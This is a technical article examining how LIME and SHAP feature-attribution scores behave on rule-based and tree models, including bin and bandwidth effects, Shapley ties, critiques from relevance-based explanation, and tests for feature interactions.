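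The formula and the software differ slightly for the second instance, mostly because the formula column assumes even draws within each bin. The bell curve puts fewer values near the edges, so only 12% of the draws in the lowest bin for x3 reach 0.2. With that share, the formula gives −0.21, 0.12 and −0.18. Lopardo and colleagues also used 1,000 random points as training data, so their bin edges were not exactly at the quarters. Random sampling adds an error of about 0.01 to each score.

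### Changing the bins

Because only the bins matter, any two instances in the same bins get the same explanation, up to sampling noise. The example rule outputs 1 for (0.4, 0.7, 0.22) and 0 for (0.4, 0.55, 0.1). These instances share all three bins, so LIME gives both scores of about 0.21, 0.11 and −0.16 for output 1. Garreau and von Luxburg see some benefit in this, since small changes to an instance usually don't change its explanation. But the explanation can change completely when a value crosses a bin edge, whether or not the model's output changes there.

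If the two ends of a printed range would plausibly lead to different decisions, a user can tell that the score is an average over both. Explaining a few similar cases with different outcomes is a more direct test.

Narrower bins help at most feature values, but not at a threshold. With deciles, an x3 of 0.24 is in the bin from 0.2 to 0.3, where every value passes, and its score becomes positive. But with decile edges at exactly 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the software would put x3 = 0.20 in the bin from 0.1 to 0.2, where every other value fails, and its score would be −0.18. With edges estimated from 1,000 random points, 0.20 is about equally likely to fall just above or just below an edge, and the sign of its score depends on which side it falls. Narrower bins also make the scores noisier, because fewer samples share a bin with the instance.

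Someone who knows the thresholds can supply custom bins. With one edge per feature, at 0.5 and just below 0.6 and 0.2, the wide-bandwidth scores are −0.32, −0.40 and 0.20 for the first instance and −0.32, 0.40 and 0.20 for the second. All the signs are now correct. The tie between x1 and x2 is gone too, although x2 gets the larger score because its condition is harder to meet, and not because of its distance from the threshold. However, the linear function still accounts for only 52% of the variance in the rule's output. The rest is interaction, which no choice of bins can turn into separate contributions. (And a person who knows the thresholds could simply read the rule.)

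With the default bins, the fit is far worse. For the first instance, the linear function accounts for about 13% of the variance (R²) and predicts −0.12, where the rule returns 0. The lime package computes both R² and the prediction, so a user can check them before reading the scores. But an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee correct scores. For the second instance, the linear function predicts −0.04, close to the true 0, and the score for x3 still has the wrong sign.

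### Credit from a distant region

LIME can also credit a feature in places where the model is completely flat. Take a model of two features that returns 1 if both are at most 0.25 and 0 otherwise. With four bins and a wide bandwidth:

| Instance | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| (0.1, 0.95) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.08 |

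In the last row, the region where the output is 1 is at the other end of the range of x2, so changing x1 alone can't affect the output. But x1 still scores as highly as it does inside the region, because its bin lines up with the region. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same pattern when they ran the software on a regression tree fitted to a single bump, and they consider it undesirable. Their formula for trees shows that this pattern is general, because a tree is a sum of boxes, each with its own output, and each box adds to the score of every feature whose bin lines up with it.

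You can detect the problem by varying x1 over its whole range while holding the other features at the instance's values. If the output never changes, the score describes x1's effect at other inputs. The score may still be useful to someone who wants to know how x1 ≤ 0.25 affects the output on average, which is close to the third question in the first section, but it's misleading for someone who wants to know what x1 does in this case.

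Changing the settings helps little. At the default bandwidth, the score of x1 is 0.34 inside the region and 0.22 outside. But it is the same at x2 = 0.3 as at x2 = 0.95, because the weights depend on how many features fall in different bins, not on how far apart those bins are. Using ten bins instead of four lowers the wide-bandwidth score only from 0.25 to 0.21. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest weights that also use distances. They expect the problem to shrink as the number of features grows, because a box then rarely lines up with an instance in many features at once.

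Using actual distances may cause a different problem. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, earlier analysed a modified LIME that used them. For the model 10x1 − 10x2, a bandwidth of 1 gave scores of about 11.4 and −4.1, but a bandwidth of 0.53 brought the score of x2 to zero. They later attributed this mainly to that version's simplified sampling.

### Signs that change with the bandwidth

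In the default version of LIME, the bandwidth has no effect on the scores of a linear model or any other additive model. It cancels out, and each score reduces to the feature's average contribution in its own bin minus its average over the other bins. For a single rule such as the example rule, the bandwidth changes the size of the scores but not their signs. If changing the bandwidth flips a sign, the model has interactions that a single rule can't produce.

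A tree with two paths to output 1 is enough. Suppose the model returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both at most 0.25, and also if x1 is above 0.25 and x2 is above 0.5. The instance (0.1, 0.1) gets a 1. The score of x1 is:

| Bandwidth | Score of x1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 1.06 (default for two features) | −0.10 |
| Very wide | −0.25 |

Either sign for x1's weight is defensible. With x2 at 0.1, the output is 1 only because x1 is low, and a narrow bandwidth captures this. A wide bandwidth instead reflects most other values of x2, where a low x1 rules out an output of 1. LIME reports a single weight for x1, which doesn't show that a different bandwidth would reverse the sign.

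Garreau and von Luxburg varied the bandwidth on a real dataset, using a smooth non-linear model of wine quality, and saw the third feature's score change sign. They advise using a wide bandwidth and consider the default satisfactory. A wide bandwidth makes the scores more stable, but it moves LIME further from its original idea of explaining the model near the instance.

Narrowing the bandwidth is not a practical way to get a more local explanation. With ten features and four bins each, only about one artificial sample in a million shares every bin with the instance, so a run of 5,000 will almost certainly contain none. At a narrow bandwidth, the scores therefore depend on the few samples that happen to be closest, and the ridge penalty starts to pull the scores towards zero. Rerunning LIME at half and double the default bandwidth is more useful. If an important score changes sign, a single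 score for that feature is not a safe explanation at any bandwidth.

### Turning the bins off

The lime package has an option to skip the binning. It then draws each feature from a bell curve, centred on the training data's mean or, if the user asks for it, on the instance. The weights use actual distances, and the coefficients become slopes. (Centring the samples on the instance has no effect while binning is on.)

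A score then no longer depends on which other values share a bin with the instance. For the example rule, with samples centred on the mean and the default bandwidth, the slopes per standard deviation are about −0.06, 0.11 and 0.02 for (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), and −0.16, 0.19 and 0.07 for (0.51, 0.60, 0.20). Every sign correctly gives the direction in which the feature pushes the output. But a slope measures something different from a binned score. The positive slope for x2 in the first instance means that a higher x2 would tend to help, but a reader could easily think it means that x2 = 0.1 already helps.

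Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how well LIME fits a random forest of 200 trees that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. Across 120 people, the median R² was 0.545 without binning, and a fifth of the explanations had an R² below 0.5. With LIME's own binning, the median was about 0.62. That is much better than on the example rule, perhaps because averaging 200 trees smooths out many of the steps, but still leaves over a third of the local variation unexplained.

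R² can also stay almost the same when the scores change. Patel rounded age to one of three values before the forest received it, which changed LIME's median score for age by about three times as much as rerunning LIME did. The median R² only went from 0.545 to 0.544. With five or ten age values, the change in the score was no larger than the difference between two runs on the same input. Patel therefore recommends measuring this run-to-run noise before interpreting a difference between two explanations, which takes only a few extra runs.

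Another option is to replace the linear function with a tree-based surrogate, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) does. A small tree can represent "x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.6" directly, which no list of coefficients can. However, the standard LIME package requires a surrogate with coefficients, so a user can't simply plug in an ordinary decision tree.

### Where LIME does well

LIME works better on rules about words. Its text version deletes random words from the document and records each word as 1 if it remains and 0 if it doesn't. These features exactly match conditions such as "the word 'food' is present", much as custom bins do for numbers. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, tested it on a small tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Those three words got large scores, and all the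 others scored near zero. They also proved that this holds in general for products of such conditions, and that for linear models a word's score is roughly proportional to its weight times its value in the document.

The sign of a word's score can still depend on the bandwidth. In one of their examples, the score of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, with the default at 0.25. LIME also can't score a missing word, even if its absence decided the output, because LIME only deletes words.

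For numerical data, the evidence on additive models is mixed. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared explanations with the true contributions to the log-odds in logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose log-odds are additive. LIME was more accurate than SHAP on two of the three similarity measures but less robust. The results also varied with the dataset and its preparation.

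Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, reached a less favourable result on models built as sums of separate functions, some of which took several features at once. Their error measure is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the explanation has exactly the right proportions:

| Dataset | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
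| Boston housing | curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston housing | neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO (credit) | curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO (credit) | neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |

These numbers are consistent with the proof that LIME handles additive models feature by feature. Carmichael and Scheirer converted LIME's slopes into contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's value, which is exact for a straight line through zero but not for a curve. So part of the error probably comes from curvature, which also made the slope of x1² a poor measure of its contribution. On 2,000 artificial models, the errors of all the methods they tested, including SHAP, grew with the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction.

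## Dividing credit among features: Shapley values on rules

In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, SHAP recovered additive models almost perfectly. Credit for a rule is harder to divide among features because the rule's conditions only have an effect together. SHAP splits this joint effect using a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in the 1950s.

The calculation starts from a value function, v(S), which assigns a number to each set S of known features. SHAP uses the model's average output when the features in S have the instance's values and the rest vary. Now suppose someone learns the values one at a time. Each new value shifts the average output, and that feature gets the shift as its credit. The credit depends on the order, so Shapley's formula averages it over all orders:

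> φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the total number. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

### The example rule in full

The example rule returns 1 if x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≥ 0.6 and x3 ≥ 0.2. For the instance (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), v is 0.16 when all three values are unknown. Learning x3 alone raises it to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, because x3 passes. Learning x1 or x2 takes it to 0, where it stays. Three features have six possible orders:

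| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.04 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Average | −0.087 | −0.087 | +0.013 |

The averages add up to −0.16, which is the actual output of 0 minus the average output. They always add up to this difference because the credits in each row do. Shapley proved that, for a given value function, his formula is the only one with this property and three others: interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes v gets 0, and a feature's score in the sum of two games is the sum of its scores in each game.

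SHAP uses the instance's exact values, so it avoids the errors that LIME's bins caused. At (0.51, 0.60, 0.20), where only x1 fails, the scores are −0.32, 0.13 and 0.03. All three signs are right, whereas LIME gave x3 a score of −0.20. But x1 would also get −0.32 if its value were 0.99, because a value's distance from its threshold doesn't affect the scores as long as it stays on the same side.

### Why failed conditions tie

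x1 and x2 tie because of the form of the rule. Suppose a rule joins any number of conditions with "and", each on a different feature, and an instance fails the conditions on features i and j. Let S be any set of the other features.

1. Adding i to S fixes a value that fails, so every input in the average gets a 0 and v(S ∪ {i}) = 0. The same holds for j. Either feature therefore changes the average by −v(S).
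2. If the set already contains j, the average is already 0 and adding i changes nothing. The same holds with i and j swapped.

Every term in the formula for φi therefore has a matching term with the same weight in the formula for φj, so φi = φj.

The proof doesn't use the thresholds or the distribution of the inputs, so the tie is exact for any data, including correlated features, and more samples won't break it. But the proof depends on a single failed condition forcing the output to 0, so the tie may not hold in a tree where several paths lead to an output of 1.

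The tie is a fault only if the reader wants to know how far each feature is from its threshold, as Lopardo and colleagues did. They also ask that a score be positive if the feature meets its condition and negative if it fails, which SHAP satisfies for a rule like this one with independent features. With features scaled from 0 to 1, their formula scores a feature as 1 minus its distance from the threshold, and makes the score negative if the feature fails. The scores here would be −0.9 for x1, −0.5 for x2 and 0.8 for x3. This breaks the tie, but it ranks x3, which is irrelevant to the prediction, above x2, which guarantees it. The scores also no longer add up to a change in output.

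### TreeSHAP and the treatment of unknown features

Three features form only eight sets, but 30 form more than a billion, so general-purpose SHAP software samples the sets when there are many features. For some rule-based models, exact scores probably can't be computed quickly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) note in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that computing them is #P-hard for yes-or-no models written as rules joined by "or". This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

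Trees are easier because each input follows exactly one path. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and several co-authors later added to the shap software package, uses this to compute scores in a reasonable time without sampling the sets. If an ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees, TreeSHAP computes scores for each tree and adds them up to get the correct scores for the whole ensemble.

"Exact" here means exact for a particular value function, and the package offers two. If the user supplies background data, TreeSHAP fills in the unknown features with values from those inputs, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. Without background data, it follows both branches at each split on an unknown feature and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.

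These can give different scores for the same model. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each "yes" in half of all cases and both "yes" in 40%, and the model returns 1 if both are "yes". For a case with two yeses:

| Value function | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background data | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Branch shares, tree splits on x1 first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Branch shares, tree splits on x2 first | 0.15 | 0.45 |

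Both trees compute the same function, and neither the data nor the function favours either feature. The difference comes from the second split. If the tree splits on x1 first, only cases with a "yes" on x1 reach the split on x2, and 80% of them are also "yes" on x2. So learning only that x1 is "yes" raises the average from 0.4 to 0.8, while learning only that x2 is "yes" raises it to 0.5, because half of all cases go each way at the first split. For a model with correlated features, it is therefore safer to supply background data, or at least to report which option produced the scores.

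Another value function averages only over inputs that are consistent with the known values. This gives 0.30 to each feature in the table, but it can credit a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the data for the example rule include x4, an exact copy of x1 that the rule ignores. Anyone who knows x4 also knows x1, so x1, x2 and x4 each get −0.057 and x3 gets 0.01. With background data, x4 gets 0 and the other features keep the scores they had without it. An auditor who wants to know what the model uses would prefer the scores from background data, but someone who wants to predict the output from partial information might prefer the others.

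A fourth option replaces unknown features with the values of one baseline input. This can change the scores completely, as it does for the example rule at (0.6, 0.1, 0.4):

| Unknown features replaced by | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | −0.087 | −0.087 | 0.013 |
| Baseline (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), which gets a 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Baseline (0.4, 0.8, 0.1), which gets a 0 | −0.167 | −0.167 | 0.333 |
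| Baseline (0.9, 0.3, 0.1), which gets a 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tie holds in every row, as proved. But x3's score can be anywhere from zero to the largest, depending on the comparison.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé have argued in a series of papers that Shapley scores are unsafe as explanations. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) distinguishes the complaint that software approximates the exact scores badly from the complaint that even the exact scores mislead. TreeSHAP largely resolves the first complaint for trees, but the second is more serious.

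Marques-Silva and Huang illustrate it with a small decision tree in *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024). A college uses the tree to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts 4 for those studying arts who come from non-urban homes, 7 for those studying arts who come from urban homes, and 0 for those studying humanities or sciences. The instance to explain is an honours science student from an urban home, so the prediction is 1.

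Honours status alone guarantees this prediction, and nothing else could change it. Home and subject are irrelevant in the sense defined earlier, because neither appears in any abductive explanation. Yet if all combinations of features are equally likely, honours status scores 0, the urban home scores 0.083 and studying sciences scores −0.5. The zero comes from four changes that cancel:

| Already known | Average before | Average after learning "honours" | Change | Weight | Product |
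|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 | −0.139 |
| Urban home | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 | −0.111 |
| Sciences | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/6 | +0.083 |
| Both | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/3 | +0.167 |

Learning that the student is in honours lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 1 for someone who knows nothing else about her, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 for someone who already knows that she studies sciences. So honours status has a large effect in every row, but the direction varies. Sciences gets its score because subject makes a large difference before someone knows that she is an honours student, and none afterwards.

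Marques-Silva and Huang then change the tree's predictions for arts students without honours from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3. This doesn't affect the prediction for any honours student, but the scores become 0.28 for honours status, 0.03 for home and −0.22 for sciences. Honours status moves from last place to first. They call the reason "inscrutable", but the table above shows it. The average output without honours status has changed, and every score is measured against such averages.

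A user can look for this kind of cancellation by checking the separate changes behind a score. A score of 0 can come from changes that range from −0.67 to +0.50 and cancel out, which is very different from every change being 0.

### Asking about one class

One objection to this example is that it explains the wrong output. If the question is why the model predicted 1 and not some other number, the size of the other predictions shouldn't matter. The output to explain would then be 1 if the prediction is one activity and 0 otherwise. This output depends only on honours status and averages 0.5 over all students, so honours status gets +0.5 and the other two features get 0.

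Létoffé and colleagues tested this remedy on six small trees from earlier papers in the series, running the SHAP software on all 112 possible inputs. In 43 cases, an irrelevant feature got a larger score in absolute value than a relevant one. This never happened when they explained "same class or not" instead. The change adds almost no computing time and is a sensible default whenever the classes are categories numbered arbitrarily.

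But it can't help a model with only two classes, because "same class or not" is then either the original output or the original output with its two values swapped. In the example rule, the irrelevant feature x3 would still get a nonzero score, −0.013 instead of 0.013. Marques-Silva and Huang counted such cases among all yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In over 99% of the functions, an irrelevant feature got a nonzero score for at least one input, and in over 55% one outscored a relevant feature. An irrelevant feature got the largest score in only 1.9%, and no function had the complete reversal seen in the college example. These percentages give equal weight to every possible function, and most of those functions look nothing like a trained model.

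In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) looked at published models instead. In a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7%). The figure was 16.8% for a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, and between 11.5% and 33.3% for five decision diagrams they built from public datasets. They treated all combinations of feature values as equally likely, so the rate among real patients could be higher or lower.

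One of the meningitis cases shows such a mismatch. The patient is over five years old, lives in a rural area, isn't vomiting and has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Age and rural residence together guarantee the prediction, as do age and the absence of vomiting. Age scores 0.357, while residence and vomiting each score 0.045. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, yet it scores −0.143. The score is negative because petechiae alone would guarantee the same prediction in this tree, so their absence makes it less likely on average. A clinician could reasonably want to know that the tree made this prediction without a sign that usually supports it, but would be wrong to think that the absence of petechiae mattered more than residence in fixing the result.

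Similar examples exist for models whose outputs are meaningful numbers rather than arbitrary labels. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, describe a model of two features, each spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5. If x1 is at least 0.5, the output is x1. Otherwise it is x2 + 1 when x2 is at least 0.5, and x2 − 2 when x2 is lower. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and fixing x1 is enough to guarantee it. But learning x1 first raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, while learning it after x2 lowers the average from 1.5 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 0.5. Létoffé and colleagues also built versions without jumps that have the same problem, and argued that these can be made as smooth as one likes.

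One can still turn a numerical output into a yes-or-no question. If the question is whether the output lies within 0.2 of 1, x1 gets 0.8 and x2 gets 0. But a person who asks about a predicted price usually cares how different the alternative was, and the yes-or-no version removes that information.

Replacing unknown features with a baseline doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model returns 1 if x1 = 1 and 2 × x2 otherwise. For the instance (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1 and Shapley values give x2 all the credit, although x1 = 1 alone guarantees that output. Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their early experiments on yes-or-no models, baselines produced many more mismatches than averages did.

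### Two meanings of "no influence"

A broader reply is that average contribution and guaranteed sufficiency are different quantities, so they need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva list this among the criticisms they received. They answer that they can't see what a score could mean if it is zero for the only feature that matters and large for features that don't. They also quote an early paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to individual predictions in 2010 and promised that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get 0.

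The disagreement is mostly about that phrase. In Shapley's mathematics, a feature has no influence if it never changes the average output, whatever else is known, and any such feature does get 0. In the critics' sense, a feature has no influence if it appears in no abductive explanation. The student's subject has no influence in the critics' sense but plenty in Shapley's. Both *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* and a 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues define scores as "misleading" when they fail to match relevance. The examples prove that SHAP misleads only if we accept that definition. Otherwise, they prove the narrower result that SHAP doesn't measure relevance.

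The critics' argument from adversarial examples is not independent evidence against SHAP. They prove that the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction never include an irrelevant feature. These sets are the contrastive explanations, which by the duality described earlier contain exactly the same features as the abductive ones, so the argument relies on the same test in another form.

The narrower result still matters in practice, because many people will read a score of 0 as "this feature didn't matter", and in the college example they would be badly wrong. The critics are right that SHAP can't support that reading, but they go too far when they treat the scores as meaningless. The −0.5 for sciences correctly describes how that feature moved the output from its average.

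The published debate has been rather one-sided, and much of the case for SHAP appears in the critics' own papers as objections they rebut. The 2026 overview also quotes a defence that appeals to SHAP's wide use and its role in scientific discoveries, and replies that popularity can't establish rigour. NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), the paper on yes-or-no models, and its authors recommend reading the public reviews. Later papers in the series appeared in *Communications of the ACM* and at the AAAI conference.

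### Scores built from guarantees

The critics don't reject Shapley's formula. They blame the value function, and propose replacing the average output with a test of sufficiency:

> v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature then gets credit in the orders where the output becomes guaranteed when we learn that feature's value. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure the power of voters, who get credit when they turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

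| Case | SHAP scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Example rule: x1, x2, x3 | −0.087, −0.087, 0.013 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| College: honours, home, subject | 0, 0.083, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Meningitis: age, residence, vomiting, petechiae | 0.357, 0.045, 0.045, −0.143 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17, 0 |

Létoffé and colleagues prove that a corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores stay the same if the other classes are renumbered, so the second college tree gets the same scores as the first. The value function also doesn't need to average outputs, so it works for classes with no numerical meaning.

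The corrected scores also have drawbacks. They are never negative, so they can't show that petechiae would have supported the diagnosis. They always add up to 1, so they don't reflect the size of the output or how unusual it is. A set of features that leaves the prediction unchanged for 99% of inputs counts no more than an empty set. x1 and x2 still get equal scores, because each guarantees the output on its own.

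The corrected scores can also be harder to compute than ordinary SHAP scores. For certain logical circuits, ordinary SHAP scores take a manageable amount of time, but computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. Even checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction can require a proof about the whole model.

### Comparing the two rankings

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduced nuSHAP, a tool that estimates corrected scores. It draws random orders of the features and replaces the proof of sufficiency with a check against a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features gets the same prediction. This is fast, but an insufficient set can pass if the sample contains no counterexample.

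They compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP software on 50 instances from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both tools used the same sampled inputs. They measured agreement on the top five features with rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the first places. The 2026 overview reports the same results. The table shows the mean overlap when SHAP's scores are ranked by absolute value, which seems the fairer comparison because corrected scores have no signs. The last column shows the overlap expected between two random rankings.

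| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| dna | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| adult | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

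Both papers summarise these results as "essentially no correlation", which fits MNIST and perhaps coil2000, but not the other datasets. On every tabular dataset the overlap is higher than chance, and on iris the rankings are close to identical. Marques-Silva and colleagues also find it surprising that the overlap never reached 1 on corral and mux6, but it can't reach 1 with their settings because the measure stops at the fifth feature. Identical rankings score about 0.97, or 0.94 on iris, which has only four features. The highest values they report for iris, corral and mux6 match these limits, so some of the rankings probably agreed completely.

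The low overlap on MNIST is hard to interpret. The sample averaged about 2,900 images of 784 pixels each. A few pixel values can be enough to separate one image from every sampled image with a different label. nuSHAP then counts those pixels as sufficient, even though they don't guarantee the model's prediction on images outside the sample. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on a sample may not fully match the model's true explanations, so it is odd that they also describe nuSHAP as guaranteed not to mislead.

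Corral and mux6 provide a cleaner comparison. Each has six yes-or-no features, so there are only 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained nearly all of them. The sufficiency check was therefore close to exact, and the remaining disagreement mostly reflects the difference between measuring a feature's average contribution and checking which features guarantee the output. Two tools that measure different quantities should sometimes rank features differently. The overlap can't show which ranking is right, because that depends on whether the reader wants to know what moved the output from its average or what guaranteed it.

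## Testing whether a list of feature scores is enough

A list with one score per feature can fully describe a model only if the features contribute separately. Anyone who can run the model can test this, often with a few extra runs.

### Two models with identical scores

An exclusive-or returns 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average output is then 0.5, and the output for the instance (1, 0) is 1. Learning either of the instance's values alone leaves the average at 0.5, but learning both raises it to 1. Shapley's formula splits this joint increase of 0.5 equally, so each feature scores 0.25.

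The additive model (x1 + 1 − x2)/2 has the same output at this instance, the same average and the same Shapley scores. But the two models respond differently to changes:

| Change to (1, 0) | Exclusive-or | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Flip x1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flip x2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flip both | 1 | 0 |

LIME's scores for the exclusive-or fall to zero at a very wide bandwidth, because the average output is 0.5 whatever the value of either feature. At the default bandwidth, they are about 0.22 each. Neither LIME's scores nor SHAP's show that the features affect the output only in combination. LIME's poor fit is a warning, however, because its linear function accounts for only 9% of the variance at the default bandwidth, compared with 100% for the additive model.

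Splitting joint effects equally is also a choice. When Belahcen and Mussard instead divided them according to how they build up between two inputs, the ranking of features changed in 12.3% of cases in a German credit dataset.

### Checking the fit on fresh samples

To test a surrogate such as LIME's, draw new altered inputs, run both the model and the surrogate on them, and compute

> R² = 1 − Σ(surrogate − model)² / Σ(model − average)²

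An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than always guessing the model's average output, and a negative value is worse than that. R² should be measured on new samples because a surrogate with many coefficients can fit its own samples by chance. If you fit 100 coefficients to 200 samples of pure noise, R² is about 0.5 on those samples and about −1 on new ones. The lime package computes R² on the samples it used for fitting. This matters little with 5,000 samples and ten features, but more with a long text and few samples. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 new samples for each input they explained in *SPEX*.

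The fresh samples should come from the region the reader cares about. The example rule returns 0 for every input within 0.1 of the instance (0.6, 0.1, 0.4). A surrogate that always returns 0 fits these inputs perfectly, but R² is undefined because the output never varies. It therefore helps to report how many samples got a different output than the instance did.

A low R² can come from too few samples, from curvature or from interactions between features. More samples fix the first problem, and a sum of one-feature curves fixes the second. If the fit is still poor, the features interact. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that as they added samples, a linear surrogate for language and image models stopped improving, while one with interactions continued to improve.

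### What the Shapley scores leave unexplained

SHAP scores can be checked even though SHAP has no separate fitting step. Adding the scores of any set of known features to the average output gives a prediction for that set. For the example rule, we can compare these predictions with the actual averages.

| Known features | Actual average | Implied by scores | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
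| x1 alone, or x2 alone | 0 | 0.073 | −0.073 |
| x3 alone | 0.20 | 0.173 | 0.027 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | −0.013 | 0.013 |
| x3 with either x1 or x2 | 0 | 0.087 | −0.087 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last rows match for every model, so only the other rows test whether the features act separately. An additive model has zero residuals in every row. Here the largest residual is as large as the largest score, and R² across the eight sets is 0.46. For the exclusive-or, R² is 0.33.

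The fit can be even worse on language models. Butler and colleagues report an R² below 0 for SHAP scores used as a surrogate in this way. One likely reason is that Shapley's formula gives most weight to very small and very large sets of features, while a random test sample hides about half of the words.

### Measuring the interaction of a pair

Residuals show that something is missing, but not which features are responsible. The pairwise Shapley interaction index measures this for two features, i and j:

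> Iij = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. The second bracket is the effect of learning both values minus the effects of learning each one alone. If the features contribute separately, it is zero for every S. With three features, S is either empty or contains just the third feature, and both cases have a weight of 1/2:

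| Pair | Third feature unknown | Third feature known | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16 | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.18 |
| x1 and x3 | 0 − 0 − 0.20 + 0.16 = −0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |
| x2 and x3 | 0 − 0 − 0.20 + 0.16 = −0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |

The 0.18 means that the two failed conditions are redundant. With x3 unknown, learning either x1 or x2 lowers the average from 0.16 to 0. If these effects were separate, learning both would lower it by 0.32, to an impossible −0.16. The actual drop is 0.16, and the interaction accounts for the difference. The small negative indices arise because x3 raises the average by 0.04 when neither x1 nor x2 is known, but has no effect once either is known.

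The sign of the index only makes sense alongside the features' separate effects. A positive index means that two features are redundant if both lower the output, but that they reinforce each other if both raise it. For example, at (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), where all three conditions hold, the index for x1 and x2 is 0.27. Each value raises the average there, and together they raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

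*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by separating AND effects, which need all of their features, from OR effects, which need any one of them. In these terms, x1 and x2 have a single OR effect of −0.16 when x3 is unknown.

Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, uses a more direct measurement that needs no sum over sets. It replaces the value of one feature in a pair with values drawn from the data, then the other's, then both at once. At (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), replacing x1 alone or x2 alone leaves the output at 0, but replacing both raises it to 0.2 on average. This shows that either feature's original value is enough to keep the output at 0.

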